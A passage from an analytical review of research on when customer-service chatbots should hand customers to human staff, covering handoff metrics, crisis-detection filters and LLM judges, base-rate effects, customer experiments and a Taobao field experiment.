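In this form the score penalises early and late handoffs equally. The full version has a setting, λ, that can favour one over the other by dividing the exponent by 1 + λ for early handoffs and by 1 − λ for late ones. With T = 1 and λ = 0.5, a handoff one message early scores 0.72 and one a message late scores 0.37. But the main results use λ = 0, which is hard to justify for a distressed customer who may leave at any moment.

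The averaging can also give a late handoff a perfect score. In an example from the paper, messages 7, 9 and 12 of a dialogue are transferable, and in message 12 the customer asks whether any human is there. A model that predicted a handoff only at message 12 would score 1, although the customer had by then been struggling for five messages.

The paper's own model combined a measure of how hard each message was to understand, a comparison with earlier messages to detect repetition, and an emotion score. One of the evaluation measures was F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The model reached an F1 of 67% on the clothing dialogues and 69% on the makeup ones, while the best competing model reached 62% on both. Removing the comparison with earlier messages lowered F1 by 3.5 and 5.5 points, and removing the emotion score lowered it by 1.1 and 3.6. In ordinary shopping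 conversations, then, repetition was a more useful warning than emotion. A follow-up by Liu, Song and colleagues (2021), *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff*, trained one model to predict both handoffs and the customer's final satisfaction rating, because each gives some information about the other.

These results are outdated. They come from small networks that learned most of their language from a few thousand dialogues, and two kinds of system have since replaced them. One is a compact model trained first on a large body of text and then on escalation decisions. According to Intercom, Fin's escalation router is of this kind. It can escalate, offer to escalate or continue, and it cites whichever of the business's guidelines applies. The offer is useful because a customer can decline it, so a false alarm does less harm.

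Yarullin reports that the router was over 98% accurate in Intercom's own test. But if only 2% of messages needed a handoff, a router that never escalated anyone would also be 98% accurate.

The other replacement is a general language model given the company's escalation policy in plain words. It needs no training data, and the company can change the policy by editing a paragraph. But it is slower and more expensive, and it may apply a complicated policy inconsistently.

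### Was escalation warranted, and did it happen?

In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) broke policies like these into smaller questions to try to make them easier to apply. One of their four tests concerns escalation in customer support. Under its policy, a handoff is warranted once a customer has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times, whether by repeating it, rewording it or complaining that nothing has been solved. A message that adds a new question, a new constraint or information that changes the situation does not count.

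SCOPE splits the question of whether the assistant followed this policy into two. The first, whether escalation was warranted, requires the whole conversation. The second, whether the reply escalated, requires only the assistant's last message. A few lines of ordinary code then compare the answers. If they match, the assistant acted correctly, either by escalating when it should have or by continuing when escalation wasn't warranted.

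A powerful model writes the questions and the code, tests them on labelled examples and on new examples designed to expose mistakes, and revises them for up to eight rounds. A cheaper model then answers the questions in daily use. Mazza and Levi used 85 labelled dialogues to develop the program and 286 to test it. The test dialogues were split almost evenly into four groups by whether escalation was warranted and whether it happened, so guessing would be right about half the time.

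| Model answering the questions | Whole policy in one prompt | SCOPE | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 56% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 89% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69% | 95% | 87% |

AFlow, a rival method that also searches for a program, did better with the two weaker models, but unlike SCOPE it could have the model write out some reasoning before answering. The comparison with the first column matters more. There, the smallest model did little better than guessing, while two larger models that reasoned at length about the undivided policy reached 89% and 78%. An inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reached 91% with a SCOPE program written for GPT-5.4 nano. Mazza and Levi estimate that running the program on a similarly priced model costs 46 times less than using the cheaper of the two larger models. At that price, a company could check every conversation instead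 of a sample.

The accuracy figures do not distinguish missed handoffs from needless ones, although missed ones are usually worse for the customer. They can also hide mistakes, because if the program wrongly marks a conversation as needing escalation and also wrongly marks it as escalated, the two answers match and the verdict counts as correct.

One error by an early version of the program shows how hard it can be to decide which requests count. A customer asks for a refund because a blender has not arrived. The assistant suggests checking the tracking page, which shows that someone signed for the parcel. The customer, who never received it, asks for the refund again, and then a third time after checking with everyone at the address. The assistant logs a report and asks for three to five business days. The program counted three requests and concluded that the customer should have reached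 a person. Under the official label, this was wrong because the second request did not count after the news about the signature changed the situation.

The label is a fair reading of the policy. Many people would still think this customer needed a person, but a company that scored its assistant this way would record the conversation as a success. This kind of test measures whether an assistant follows a rule, so its value to customers depends on the rule. Ruth doesn't ask for her fee back three times, so her assistant would also have acted correctly under the same policy.

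### Tests of distress detection

Tests for distress are also difficult because real conversations about suicide are private and scarce, so researchers tend to simulate them. Nelson and colleagues, most of whom work for the health technology company Verily, used language models to write 1,800 short messages. Half described crises such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm, abuse, psychosis or violence. The rest were routine health messages, such as those about appointments and bills. Two clinicians labelled each message as a crisis or not and agreed almost perfectly.

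Verily's filter is a language model with detailed instructions. It first decides whether a message describes a crisis and then, if so, what kind. In the first step, it missed nine of the 900 crises and raised seven false alarms, for a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. OpenAI's general moderation tool had a sensitivity of 42% and a specificity of 99.9%. A similar tool from the chip company NVIDIA had about 76% for both. The comparison favours Verily because neither of the other tools was designed to detect all the categories its filter covers. On suicide alone, sensitivity was 68% for OpenAI's tool and 76% for NVIDIA's.

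The messages were also fairly easy to classify. About 91% of the crises were explicit, and the near-perfect agreement between the clinicians suggests that few cases were in doubt. The routine messages may have been easier still. A question about an appointment is unlikely to cause a false alarm, whereas a bank customer's complaint that fees are "killing" them could. On a second set of 794 messages, drawn from an NVIDIA dataset on suicide and self-harm, the filter's sensitivity hardly changed but its specificity fell to 86%. Its lead over the other tools nearly disappeared, as they had sensitivities of 88% and 91% and specificities of 90% and 89%.

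These tests used isolated messages. In a conversation, the signs may build up gradually, and a filter has to recognise them early enough to be useful. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) compared an automated system with licensed psychologists on 400 conversations, 264 of which contained a risk. The system first raised an alarm at the same message as the psychologists in 55% of the 264. It was one turn late in 14% and at least two turns late in 21%. The paper attributes part of the gap to the difficulty of saying exactly when a risk begins. The delays still matter in customer service, where a chat may last only a few turns. Ruth sent three messages, so an alarm two turns after her first sign of distress would have come after she had left the chat.

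*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested output monitoring rather than handoff triggers. It examined a benchmark called VERA-MH to see whether an LLM judge can tell how well a chatbot has responded to a user at risk. Three language models played ten invented users with varying levels of risk and openness, and three general-purpose chatbots replied, which gave 90 conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five points, including whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it and guided the user towards human help.

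The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, and agreement between the main LLM judge and the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. The higher figure does not mean that the judge was better than a clinician, because a majority vote removes some individual mistakes and is therefore easier to agree with than a single person. When the researchers treated the judge as another rater, overall agreement was 0.76, about the same as among the clinicians alone.

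Overall agreement also doesn't show how often a judge misses the most harmful responses. Four judges caught 77% to 85% of the cases that a majority of clinicians rated potentially very harmful. A company that relied on such a judge would miss roughly one in five of its assistant's worst responses. The judges also had the full text of each conversation, which should make the task easier than deciding in the middle of a chat.

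The clinicians disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time. In 27.5% of those disagreements, one clinician saw best practice where another saw a high potential for harm. This is partly because a single item in the scoring guide can change the best rating to the worst. All the clinicians worked for the same company, Spring Health, and had trained together on the guide, so clinicians from elsewhere might disagree more.

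The clinicians found the simulated users only moderately convincing, rating the realism of their way of communicating at 2.9 out of 5 on average. The clinicians' view of how much a user disclosed matched the level the researchers intended in only 37% of ratings. This is a serious limitation for anyone interested in customers like Ruth, because a trigger is most likely to miss guarded people. Bentley and colleagues have since changed how they simulate users.

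Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, examined where LLM judges disagree. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each scored 3,000 chatbot messages from simulated conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. Agreement (alpha) was 0.80 on whether a crisis was present, and the judges were unanimous on all but 204 messages. Alpha was only 0.24 on empathy.

The judges' scores for how well the chatbot handled a crisis had an alpha of 0.77, nearly as high as the alpha for detecting one. But Anthropic's model judged 31% of the responses to crises inadequate, OpenAI's 27% and Google's only 10%. In one conversation, a user was holding the means of self-harm and a parent was present. The chatbot responded warmly but didn't give a crisis contact or involve the parent, yet Google's model gave the response full marks for both empathy and crisis handling. A company could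 therefore cut its reported failures by about two-thirds by switching from Anthropic's model to Google's as the judge, without changing its chatbot.

Agreement between judges does not show that they are right, either. A psychologist rated 173 of the messages and found a crisis in 12. Each of the three judges missed two or three of these and raised between five and 15 false alarms. Anthropic's model missed the fewest crises but raised the most false alarms, partly because it classified ordinary anger as danger. Combining the three judges did not help much, as together they still missed three crises. Twelve cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and the psychologist works for the researchers' company and helped design the test.

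Keeman and Keeman then trained a smaller judge to imitate a blend of the three, giving each more weight where the psychologist thought it was most reliable. The smaller judge found 92% of the crises that the blend identified but only 49% of all the failures. Its main advantage for a bank is privacy, because it can run on the bank's own computers without transcripts having to leave them.

So LLM judges are more dependable for deciding which conversations a person should review than for deciding whether the assistant did well. If a company uses the same score for both, that score will probably flag conversations reasonably well but measure quality poorly.

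### The base rate in practice

Nelson and colleagues' figures for suicide show how far a filter's good test performance can fall in use. In its second step, the filter had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.8%, and 87.5% of its suicide flags were correct. These figures cover only the 898 messages that passed the first step, nearly all of which were real crises. Across all 1,800 messages, sensitivity was 94.4% and specificity 99.0%. The positive predictive value stays at 87.5% because the flags are the same, 119 correct and 17 wrong.

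Suicide messages made up about 14% of the 898 and 7% of the 1,800. Applying the formula for positive predictive value to lower base rates gives:

| Share of messages about suicide | Second-step figures | Whole-test figures |
|---|---|---|
| As in the test | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 1% | 31% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 9% |

The last column is the better guide to how the whole filter would perform, but the other shows how much a small difference in specificity matters. The two specificities differ by little more than one percentage point, but this alone halves the share of correct flags when cases are rare. The difference in sensitivity has almost no effect. Nelson and colleagues' own projections for any kind of crisis vary even more. At a base rate of 1%, the filter's positive predictive value would be 56% if live messages resembled the Verily set and 7% if they resembled the NVIDIA set.

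At least ten of the 17 wrong flags fell on messages about another kind of crisis, such as self-harm, since only seven routine messages passed the first step. Sending those ten people to trained staff would not have been a waste. But the filter examines single messages, so a conversation gives it several chances to be wrong. If each harmless message has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, almost 5% of harmless five-message conversations will set one off.

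Suppose a large service receives 100,000 messages a day, 100 of them about suicide. With the second-step figures, the filter would flag 97 of the 100 and about 2,200 others. Checking them at five minutes each would take 191 hours, a full day's work for 24 people. With the whole-test figures, it would take 91 hours. A company that expected seven in eight flags to be correct, as they were in the test, would hire far too few people. Those people would spend most of their time on false alarms and might become less alert to real ones.

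*Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports that clinicians auditing the mental-health assistant Ash had to raise the threshold for review because there were more false alarms than they could keep handling.

### Two-stage screening

The usual remedy is to screen twice. A fast, sensitive first stage examines every message, and a slower, more specific second stage examines only those the first has flagged. This works because the first stage raises the base rate for the second. In the example, 4.2% of the roughly 2,300 flags are correct, so real cases are 42 times as common among the flagged messages as among the original messages.

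Suppose the second stage is an LLM judge that reads the whole conversation, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It would forward 87 of the 97 real cases and about 110 of the false alarms to staff. Staff would then spend 16 hours checking conversations instead of 191, and 44% of the 197 they checked would be real cases. However, the two stages together would miss 13 in 100 real cases, compared with three for the first stage alone.

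The calculation assumes that the two stages make mistakes independently. Two language models trained on similar text may misread the same idiom or overlook the same calm remark, in which case the second adds little. Keeman and Keeman's judges missed some of the same cases, which suggests that this risk is real. A better second stage would use new information, such as details from the customer's account or the answer to a direct question.

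In the VERA-MH test, the main judge rated half of the 90 conversations potentially very harmful because the chatbot had failed to check whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. Newer assistants may do better. However, a customer who is merely annoyed about a fee may find it intrusive to be asked about suicide.

A company can act before the second stage by matching each action to the strength of the evidence. It can give the details of a crisis line after a weak signal, offer a person after a stronger one, and transfer the chat at once if the customer describes a plan. A false alarm then usually adds only a few lines of text to the chat. Trained staff can spend their scarce time on the clearest cases, but guarded customers get the least help.

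Labelled conversations cannot settle where to set these thresholds, because the labels don't record how customers react to a handoff. A simulated user doesn't close the app when told to wait, resent a needless question or feel relieved when a person joins the chat. If customers commonly react badly to a transfer, a highly sensitive trigger could do more harm than a less sensitive one. Evidence of those reactions can come only from people who have been through a handoff or at least imagined themselves in one.

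## Experiments and surveys with customers

A handoff helps only if the customer stays for it, and some customers avoid any chatbot that might transfer them.

### Gatekeeper aversion

In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) first surveyed 400 people, in two rounds, about a recent contact with customer service. More than three-quarters of those who had used a chatbot got through within a minute, compared with a quarter to a third of those who had used a live agent. But the chatbots solved only 34% to 42% of the problems, while the agents solved 79% to 87%.

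The researchers turned this trade-off into a game about time. One channel stood for a live agent, who always solved the problem after the participant waited in line. The other stood for a chatbot, which began service at once but failed with a known probability, and the participant then had to wait in line for an agent. Suppose each wait and each round of service takes 20 seconds. The agent channel takes 40 seconds. The chatbot channel takes 20 if the chatbot succeeds and 60 if it fails, so the two are equally fast on average when the chatbot succeeds half the time. If it succeeds 75% of the time, its channel takes 30 seconds on average, ten fewer than the agent channel.

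Each participant made 33 such choices and then sat through the waits from three of them, picked at random, before collecting a fixed payment. The payment averaged $6.65 in the version with short waits and $8.14 in the version with waits twice as long. A bad choice therefore made participants wait longer, though not by much.

In the first experiment, 597 of the 771 people recruited passed the researchers' checks. These participants picked the chatbot channel less often than someone who cared only about saving time, who would have picked it in 5.5 of every 11 choices, counting ties as half. Even when the chatbot channel was faster on average, between 10% and 70% of participants chose the other channel, depending on the version of the game and the time at stake.

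Kagan and colleagues call this gatekeeper aversion, meaning reluctance to enter a service whose first stage may fail and pass the customer on. They separated its causes by changing the game one feature at a time. In the simplest version, the channels had no labels and the two-stage channel always ran through both stages. The times were adjusted to keep the averages the same. Participants picked the two-stage channel 4.47 times out of 11 when waits were short and 4.32 times when they were long, so the transfer alone put some people off. They picked it even less often when the second stage was uncertain. Labelling the channels "live agent" and "chatbot" made no detectable difference when waits were short, but reduced use of the chatbot further when they were long.

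Algorithm aversion, a dislike of dealing with a machine as such, explains only the effect of the labels. In a separate test, 100 people split 49 to 51 between two otherwise identical two-stage services, one starting with a human and the other with a chatbot. Most of the reluctance in the game therefore came from the risk of a transfer. But labels on a screen probably understate how much people prefer a human. When research assistants played the live agents in a real chat, use of the chatbot fell by another seven percentage points.

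A second experiment, with 427 new participants who passed the checks, tested two remedies. Stating the average total time in each channel raised use of the chatbot by up to 20 percentage points when waits were long, but had no significant effect when they were short. The second remedy was a chatbot that admitted when it had no solution. Compared with a chatbot that always offered a solution, right or wrong, it raised use by roughly five to ten percentage points when waits were short, but made no detectable difference when they were long.

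The third proposed remedy, faster access to staff after the chatbot fails, has weaker support. Participants chose the chatbot more often when the wait after a failure was shorter. In a simulation based on their choices, staffing costs fell by up to 14.7% when customers whom the chatbot had failed waited 10% less than those who went straight to an agent. The abstract of the published version, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, reports the aversions but none of the remedies, so a company should probably treat the remedies as less settled than the aversions.

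The game measures whether people will start with a chatbot, not whether they will accept a transfer halfway through. Once Ruth is in the chat, she has already used the first stage and cares about how long the second will take. On this evidence, it seems sensible to tell her that an adviser can join in three minutes. The game may also understate the value of openness, because participants found out immediately when the chatbot had failed, whereas Ruth has no way of knowing that her assistant's answer about refunds is false.

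### Angry customers and humanlike chatbots

A human name and face can make a chatbot's failure worse for a customer who is already angry. In *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues analysed nearly 35,000 chats between a mobile telecommunications company's chatbot and its customers, and found that a humanlike appearance was associated with lower satisfaction among angry customers. An experiment with 201 people, some of whom the researchers had made angry, gave the same result.

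The next two experiments examined why this happens. In a simulated chat with 419 angry participants, people thought worse of the company if a humanlike chatbot failed to solve their problem than if a less humanlike one did. When the chatbot solved the problem, its design made no difference. A test with 192 people indicated that humanlike chatbots raise expectations and then fail to meet them. In the last study, lowering those expectations before the chat reduced the effect.

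Crolic and colleagues recommend detecting anger early and giving angry customers a plainer chatbot, or having a humanlike one play down its abilities. This advice is easy to follow and fits what Kagan and colleagues found about openness. But a company that can detect anger could also use that signal to hand the customer to a person, and these experiments cannot show which response is better because they only compared chatbots with each other. Anger at a phone company is also a poor guide to despair, since a customer who feels hopeless may not have high expectations for a chatbot to disappoint.

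### Telling customers that people are involved

In some services, staff answer through the chatbot's window, so customers may not know they are writing to a person. In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the company tells customers this. For two weeks in February 2019, they randomly assigned 8,966 customers of a telecommunications company to different versions of a chat with "Lisa, an automated chatbot".

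The chatbot Lisa replied automatically only when the software was more than 95% confident that it had recognised what the customer wanted. Otherwise an employee approved the suggested reply, edited it or wrote a new one. Employees stepped in during 60.8% of the chats. Some customers saw a notice at the start that a human colleague would read any message Lisa could not answer. Others saw a notice only when Lisa passed a message on, some saw both, and the rest saw neither. People who watched a video of the version without notices hardly suspected that a human was involved, rating the idea 1.46 on a scale from one to seven.

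Customers who knew about the staff wrote to Lisa more as they would to a person, with longer, more complex messages and full sentences instead of keywords. The notice at the start had the larger effect. These messages increased the employees' workload because the software could handle fewer of them by itself. Current language models handle full sentences much better, so the extra work may have shrunk or disappeared since 2019.

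In a follow-up online experiment, Gnewuch and colleagues traced the change in style to customers' concern about making a good impression. In a sensitive conversation, that concern could matter more than the workload. Fuller messages would give a distress classifier more information, but a customer who worries about what an unseen employee thinks of her may not mention unpaid bills or thoughts of suicide. The researchers studied how customers wrote and did not measure whether they withheld information.

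### What people will tell a chatbot

*Sharing Secrets with Agents* (Buckley, Nurse and colleagues), a project led from the University of East Anglia, asked 491 people in the UK how comfortable they would be sharing various kinds of information with a chatbot or a human. They preferred a human for health matters, including diagnoses and mental health problems. For financial matters, whether they were telling a chatbot or a human made a significant difference only for credit scores and income. These results suggest that a customer would discuss a fee with a chatbot as readily as with a clerk, but would rather tell a person that they can't cope.

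People who have actually been in distress do not all fit that pattern. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, questioned 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had sought emotional support from AI. Most were already in treatment. The reason participants gave most often for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden others.

The two results are compatible, because the second survey included only people who had already chosen a machine, while the first asked a broader group to imagine the choice. The second group may matter more for escalation. If a customer confides in an assistant to avoid troubling anybody, suddenly transferring her to a person imposes the contact she was avoiding. Asking first whether she would like someone to join would at least leave the decision with her.

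### Whether people act on a referral

If no staff are available, an assistant can still refer the customer to a crisis line. Three randomised trials have tested ways to get people to use such a referral.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports the first experiment, which took place on Koko, an app where anonymous users support each other. Classifiers and human moderators flagged 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, and all of them saw a list of crisis services. The researchers also asked about half of them how likely they were to use the list. Only 21.8% chose "very likely". Those who gave any other answer could tap on a worry and read a short reply. For example, the app told users who feared that a helpline would send the police that this happens in under 1% of cases.

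*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) tested similar messages on the website of the Dutch national helpline, with participants who had severe suicidal thoughts and little intention of contacting it. *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) compared a hotline number with a one-minute exercise among people whose social media activity suggested they were in crisis.

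| Trial | Measure | With the added message or exercise | Usual referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroszewski and colleagues | Said they had used a crisis service | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| Van der Burgt and colleagues | Clicked a link to the helpline | 33.1% | 35.7% |
| Cohen and colleagues | Said they had used the resources provided | 78.0% | 38.6% |

The Koko percentages cover only the 41.3% of users who answered a follow-up question hours later. If everyone who did not answer had ignored the referral, uptake would be 20.5% with the added messages and 16.1% without. The large gap in Cohen and colleagues' trial is also based on self-reports, and if the exercise came with resources other than the hotline, the two percentages measure different things. Robert Morris, a co-founder of Koko, co-authored both trials.

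The Dutch trial recorded clicks, which do not depend on memory or honesty, and the difference between its groups was not significant. Yet people who read the tailored messages rated themselves more likely to contact the helpline later. Some may have done so, but the researchers could not check because the helpline is anonymous. A company that judged its referrals by customers' stated intentions would have counted these messages as a success.

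The Koko trial also suggests that a customer who denies being in danger may still need help. Of the flagged users, 281 told the app that it had made a mistake and they were not in crisis. Among those who answered the follow-up, 40.7% said they later used a crisis service, though some may have answered carelessly. If a bank's assistant asks Ruth whether she is safe and she says she is fine, the bank should not treat the matter as settled.

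No published trial appears to compare giving someone a phone number with having a person join the chat. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) still list that comparison as a question for future research in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*. They work for Crisis Text Line, which could receive such handoffs. They also cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None of the adults reported using a crisis line despite the chatbots' referrals, and some had found the referral distressing.

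The closest evidence on human referral comes from krisenchat, a German-language service on which young people write to human counsellors. In *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking*, 120 of 247 users (48.6%) said they had contacted the service or person their counsellor recommended. That is almost the same as the figure for Koko's automated messages, but the krisenchat study had no control group and the two services had different users, so it is weak evidence on whether human referral works better than automated referral.

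People's reasons for ignoring referrals suggest what a live handoff might change. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, 49 of 74 participants said they would not use a crisis line because it would not help. Among the reluctant Koko users who gave follow-up data, 53.1% said they just wanted to chat and 42.5% did not want the police called. A person who joins the conversation can immediately satisfy users who want to chat, but those who don't want the police called may be more alarmed by a bank employee, who has their name and address, than by an anonymous helpline.

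A trial could settle this, but it would have to be large. Researchers would need about 930 people at risk to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as big as the one between 39.8% and 48.9%. Finding that many would take around 770,000 conversations, assuming a base rate of 0.15% and a trigger that catches 80% of cases, or nearly 1.9 million if only 41% answered the follow-up. A small bank could not run such a trial in a reasonable time, but a large platform or a group of banks could.

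### What customers say they want

Surveys show strong support for being able to reach a person. Gartner (2026), a research firm that sells advice to customer service managers, surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. Half said that generative AI made dealing with companies easier, but 87% said it was essential that companies using it let customers reach a human agent. When Gartner asked those unwilling to use AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was being able to switch to a person.

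Survey respondents give up nothing by calling something essential, but participants in Kagan and colleagues' game had to give up time to act on their preferences. The 87% figure is good evidence that customers want the option, but it doesn't show how many would take it or how long they would wait.

In the same Gartner survey, 49% of customers said they would have been willing to use a chatbot in their latest contact with a company if it had provided one, but only 7% had used one. Gartner attributes the gap to bad experiences with chatbots, and only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. But some of those companies presumably had no chatbot, which would explain part of the gap.

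Gartner found no statistically significant change since 2022 in customers' use of companies' own chatbots. Customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside tool such as ChatGPT, which limits what any company can do about harm. If Ruth asks ChatGPT whether banks refund such fees, her bank cannot correct a wrong answer or notice that she is struggling.

Gartner (2024) surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023 and found that 64% would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Difficulty in reaching a person was among the main worries then too. Opinion may have softened since, but the published survey questions differ too much to establish a trend.

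Averages across all customers may not reflect the experience of the most vulnerable. The Payments Association's survey found that vulnerable people were more likely to abandon banking tasks, but it did not isolate the effect of chatbots. A university survey by Varadarajan and colleagues is more relevant, although it covered emotional support rather than customer service. Participants ranked honesty above warmth in a chatbot. They disagreed sharply about handoffs, with 21.8% ranking immediate connection to a human first and 24.8% ranking it last.

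Participants also wanted crisis escalation less as their problems became more severe. If bank customers are similar, those in the greatest danger will be among the least willing to accept a transfer. Respecting their wishes would leave some of them alone with the assistant, but transferring them anyway might make them close the app.

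## Field experiments in working service centres

In a field experiment, a company changes how it treats some of its real customers and compares the results. Unlike people in a game or a survey, these customers have something at stake, so they can give up on a refund or come back the next day still angry. The most relevant experiment on escalation took place at Taobao in August 2024, and Wang and colleagues published the results in May 2026.

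### Supervised chats at Taobao

Taobao already had a simple chatbot that sorted customers' problems by fixed rules and passed human workers the ones it could not solve. In May 2024 Alibaba developed an assistant based on a large language model to handle some of these chats from start to finish. The company called a chat AI-eligible if the problem was standard enough for the assistant, and only 5.8% of the chats in the experiment qualified.

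Alibaba randomly divided 647 workers into two groups. The 345 in the control group handled every chat themselves. The other 302 supervised the assistant in AI-eligible chats and handled the rest themselves. Everyone worked as usual for two weeks before the 17-day experiment. Over the whole month, the workers dealt with 680,676 chats. The researchers compared how much each group's results changed between the two periods (difference-in-differences), so that lasting differences between workers would not distort the comparison.

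Workers took over when the intention monitor flagged a request the assistant couldn't handle, or when the sentiment monitor flagged frustration or doubts about who or what was answering. Workers could also choose to take over themselves.

In one example from the paper, a customer's refund was about 8% short, and the assistant replied that there was no problem with it. After three rounds, a worker took over, found that the refund claim had left out a service fee, and returned the missing money.

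On average, though, the new arrangement made customers less happy. AI-eligible chats became about 15% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contact rose by 2.3 percentage points. That rise was not statistically significant, but the margin of error runs from a slight fall to a rise of about five points, so the result does not rule out a meaningful increase. When the researchers grouped the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

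These are the most reliable results in the paper because Alibaba assigned the workers at random. They cover the whole arrangement, including handoffs. Workers took over from the chatbot in 65% of the supervised chats, but customers in the supervised chats were still less satisfied than those served by a person from the start.

The company would not have seen this in its overall satisfaction score. Ratings in the other 94% of chats rose by 0.091 points, so the average across all chats barely moved. The Tuck School of Business, where one of the researchers works, titled its account of the study *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. That title fits the AI-eligible chats but not the service as a whole.

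### Results by type of handoff

To find out when handoffs worked, Wang and colleagues paired 11,069 supervised chats with similar AI-eligible chats that control-group workers had handled alone. The pairs matched closely on the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's record, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message.

| What happened in the supervised chat | Chats | Length | Repeat contact | Rating |
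|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation (intention monitor) | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Emotional escalation (sentiment monitor) | 954 | 50% longer | 6.0 points higher | 0.928 lower |
| Takeover started by the worker | 1,362 | 10% longer | 3.2 points lower (borderline) | 0.524 lower |
| No escalation | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear difference | 0.858 lower |

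The percentage differences in chat length given here are not the paper's figures. The paper analyses the natural logarithm of each chat's length, so a coefficient b corresponds to a proportional change of eᵇ − 1, but the paper treats b itself as the percentage change. The coefficient for emotional escalations is 0.408, which means these chats were 50% longer, while the paper states 40.8%. The coefficient for chats without an escalation is −0.646, which means they were 48% shorter, while the paper states 64.6%.

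Technical escalations went well. They took longer, but customers were about as satisfied as those served by a person throughout, and no more likely to contact the centre again. Emotional escalations had the worst results on every measure. More than half were about payments, so they are fairly similar to Ruth's complaint about a fee.

However, emotional escalations explain only a small part of the overall fall in ratings. Weighting each gap in the table by its share of the chats gives a total fall of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 in the randomised comparison. Chats that nobody took over account for about two-thirds of this total, and emotional escalations account for less than a fifth. A better sentiment monitor would therefore leave most of the dissatisfaction in place unless it also identified customers who were unhappy but did not show it.

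Wang and colleagues suspect that customers in the unescalated chats disliked the assistant's style, because they came back no more often than customers served by people. This is plausible, but repeat-contact figures leave out customers who give up. If Ruth had used this assistant and left before an alert, her chat would have been in the table's last row, and a manager who looked only at chat length and repeat contact would have thought it went well.

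### The argument for earlier handoffs

The researchers' explanation for the emotional escalations is that help came too late. The assistant missed early signs of frustration and kept trying without success, and by the time the monitor raised an alert, the customer was too annoyed to win back. Workers saw this and made less effort. The paper compares their reaction to learned helplessness, in which people give up after concluding that their actions make no difference.

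The researchers measured effort by examining what workers did after taking over a chat. They took counts from the chat logs and used a language model to score the content of the messages.

| After the handoff | Emotional escalation | Technical escalation | Takeover started by the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the worker | 8.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Worker's share of all rounds in the chat | 43% | 65% | 60% |
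| Average delay before replying | 21.0 seconds | 20.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Seeking information (1 to 3) | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.60 |
| Offering solutions (1 to 3) | 1.71 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| Chats in which the worker was proactive | 44% | 58% | 57% |
| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.69 |

These figures support the claim that emotional handoffs came late. Dividing workers' average number of rounds by their share of the chat suggests that the assistant handled about seven rounds before an emotional escalation, compared with three before a technical one and four before a takeover started by the worker. A monitor that took seven rounds to escalate an emotional conversation would probably have missed Ruth.

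The evidence that workers reduced their effort is less convincing. The largest difference in the table is in the worker's share of rounds, but this partly reflects the delay itself, because a long opening with the assistant lowers that share however hard the worker tries. Workers also sent about one message fewer and scored slightly lower on three of the four content measures. Those lower scores may partly reflect shorter chats, because the researchers had told the language model to give low scores when a very short chat contained little evidence. Two research assistants scored samples of chats without seeing the model's answers and mostly agreed with it, but they used the same scoring guide.

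Workers who write less are not necessarily making less effort. After seven rounds, the customer may already have supplied the order number and described the problem, leaving the worker fewer questions to ask. Some customers may also have stopped replying. The similar empathy scores suggest that workers had not lost interest completely, although a worker can express sympathy without doing much to solve the problem.

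Pay could also have contributed. Workers' pay for AI-eligible chats depended only on the number of chats, while their pay for other chats also depended on quality. This rule covered every type of escalation, so it cannot explain why workers put less effort into emotional escalations than technical ones. But it gave them no financial reason to persist with a difficult customer, and some reason to focus on other chats. Companies that want staff to work hard at rescuing failed conversations should probably pay more when the work is done well.

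### Why the comparison cannot settle the question

Alibaba randomly assigned workers but not types of escalation. A chat entered the emotional group because the customer had become frustrated. The researchers matched these chats to others that had begun the same way, most of which presumably never went wrong.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 chats begin alike, but ten of the customers will become angry whoever serves them. If the angry customers give a rating of 2 and the other 90 give a 4, chats handled entirely by people will average 3.8. Now suppose the assistant starts the same 100 chats, the monitor picks out the ten angry customers, and workers raise their ratings to 2.5. These ten chats will score 1.3 points lower than their matches, even though the handoff raised their ratings by half a point.

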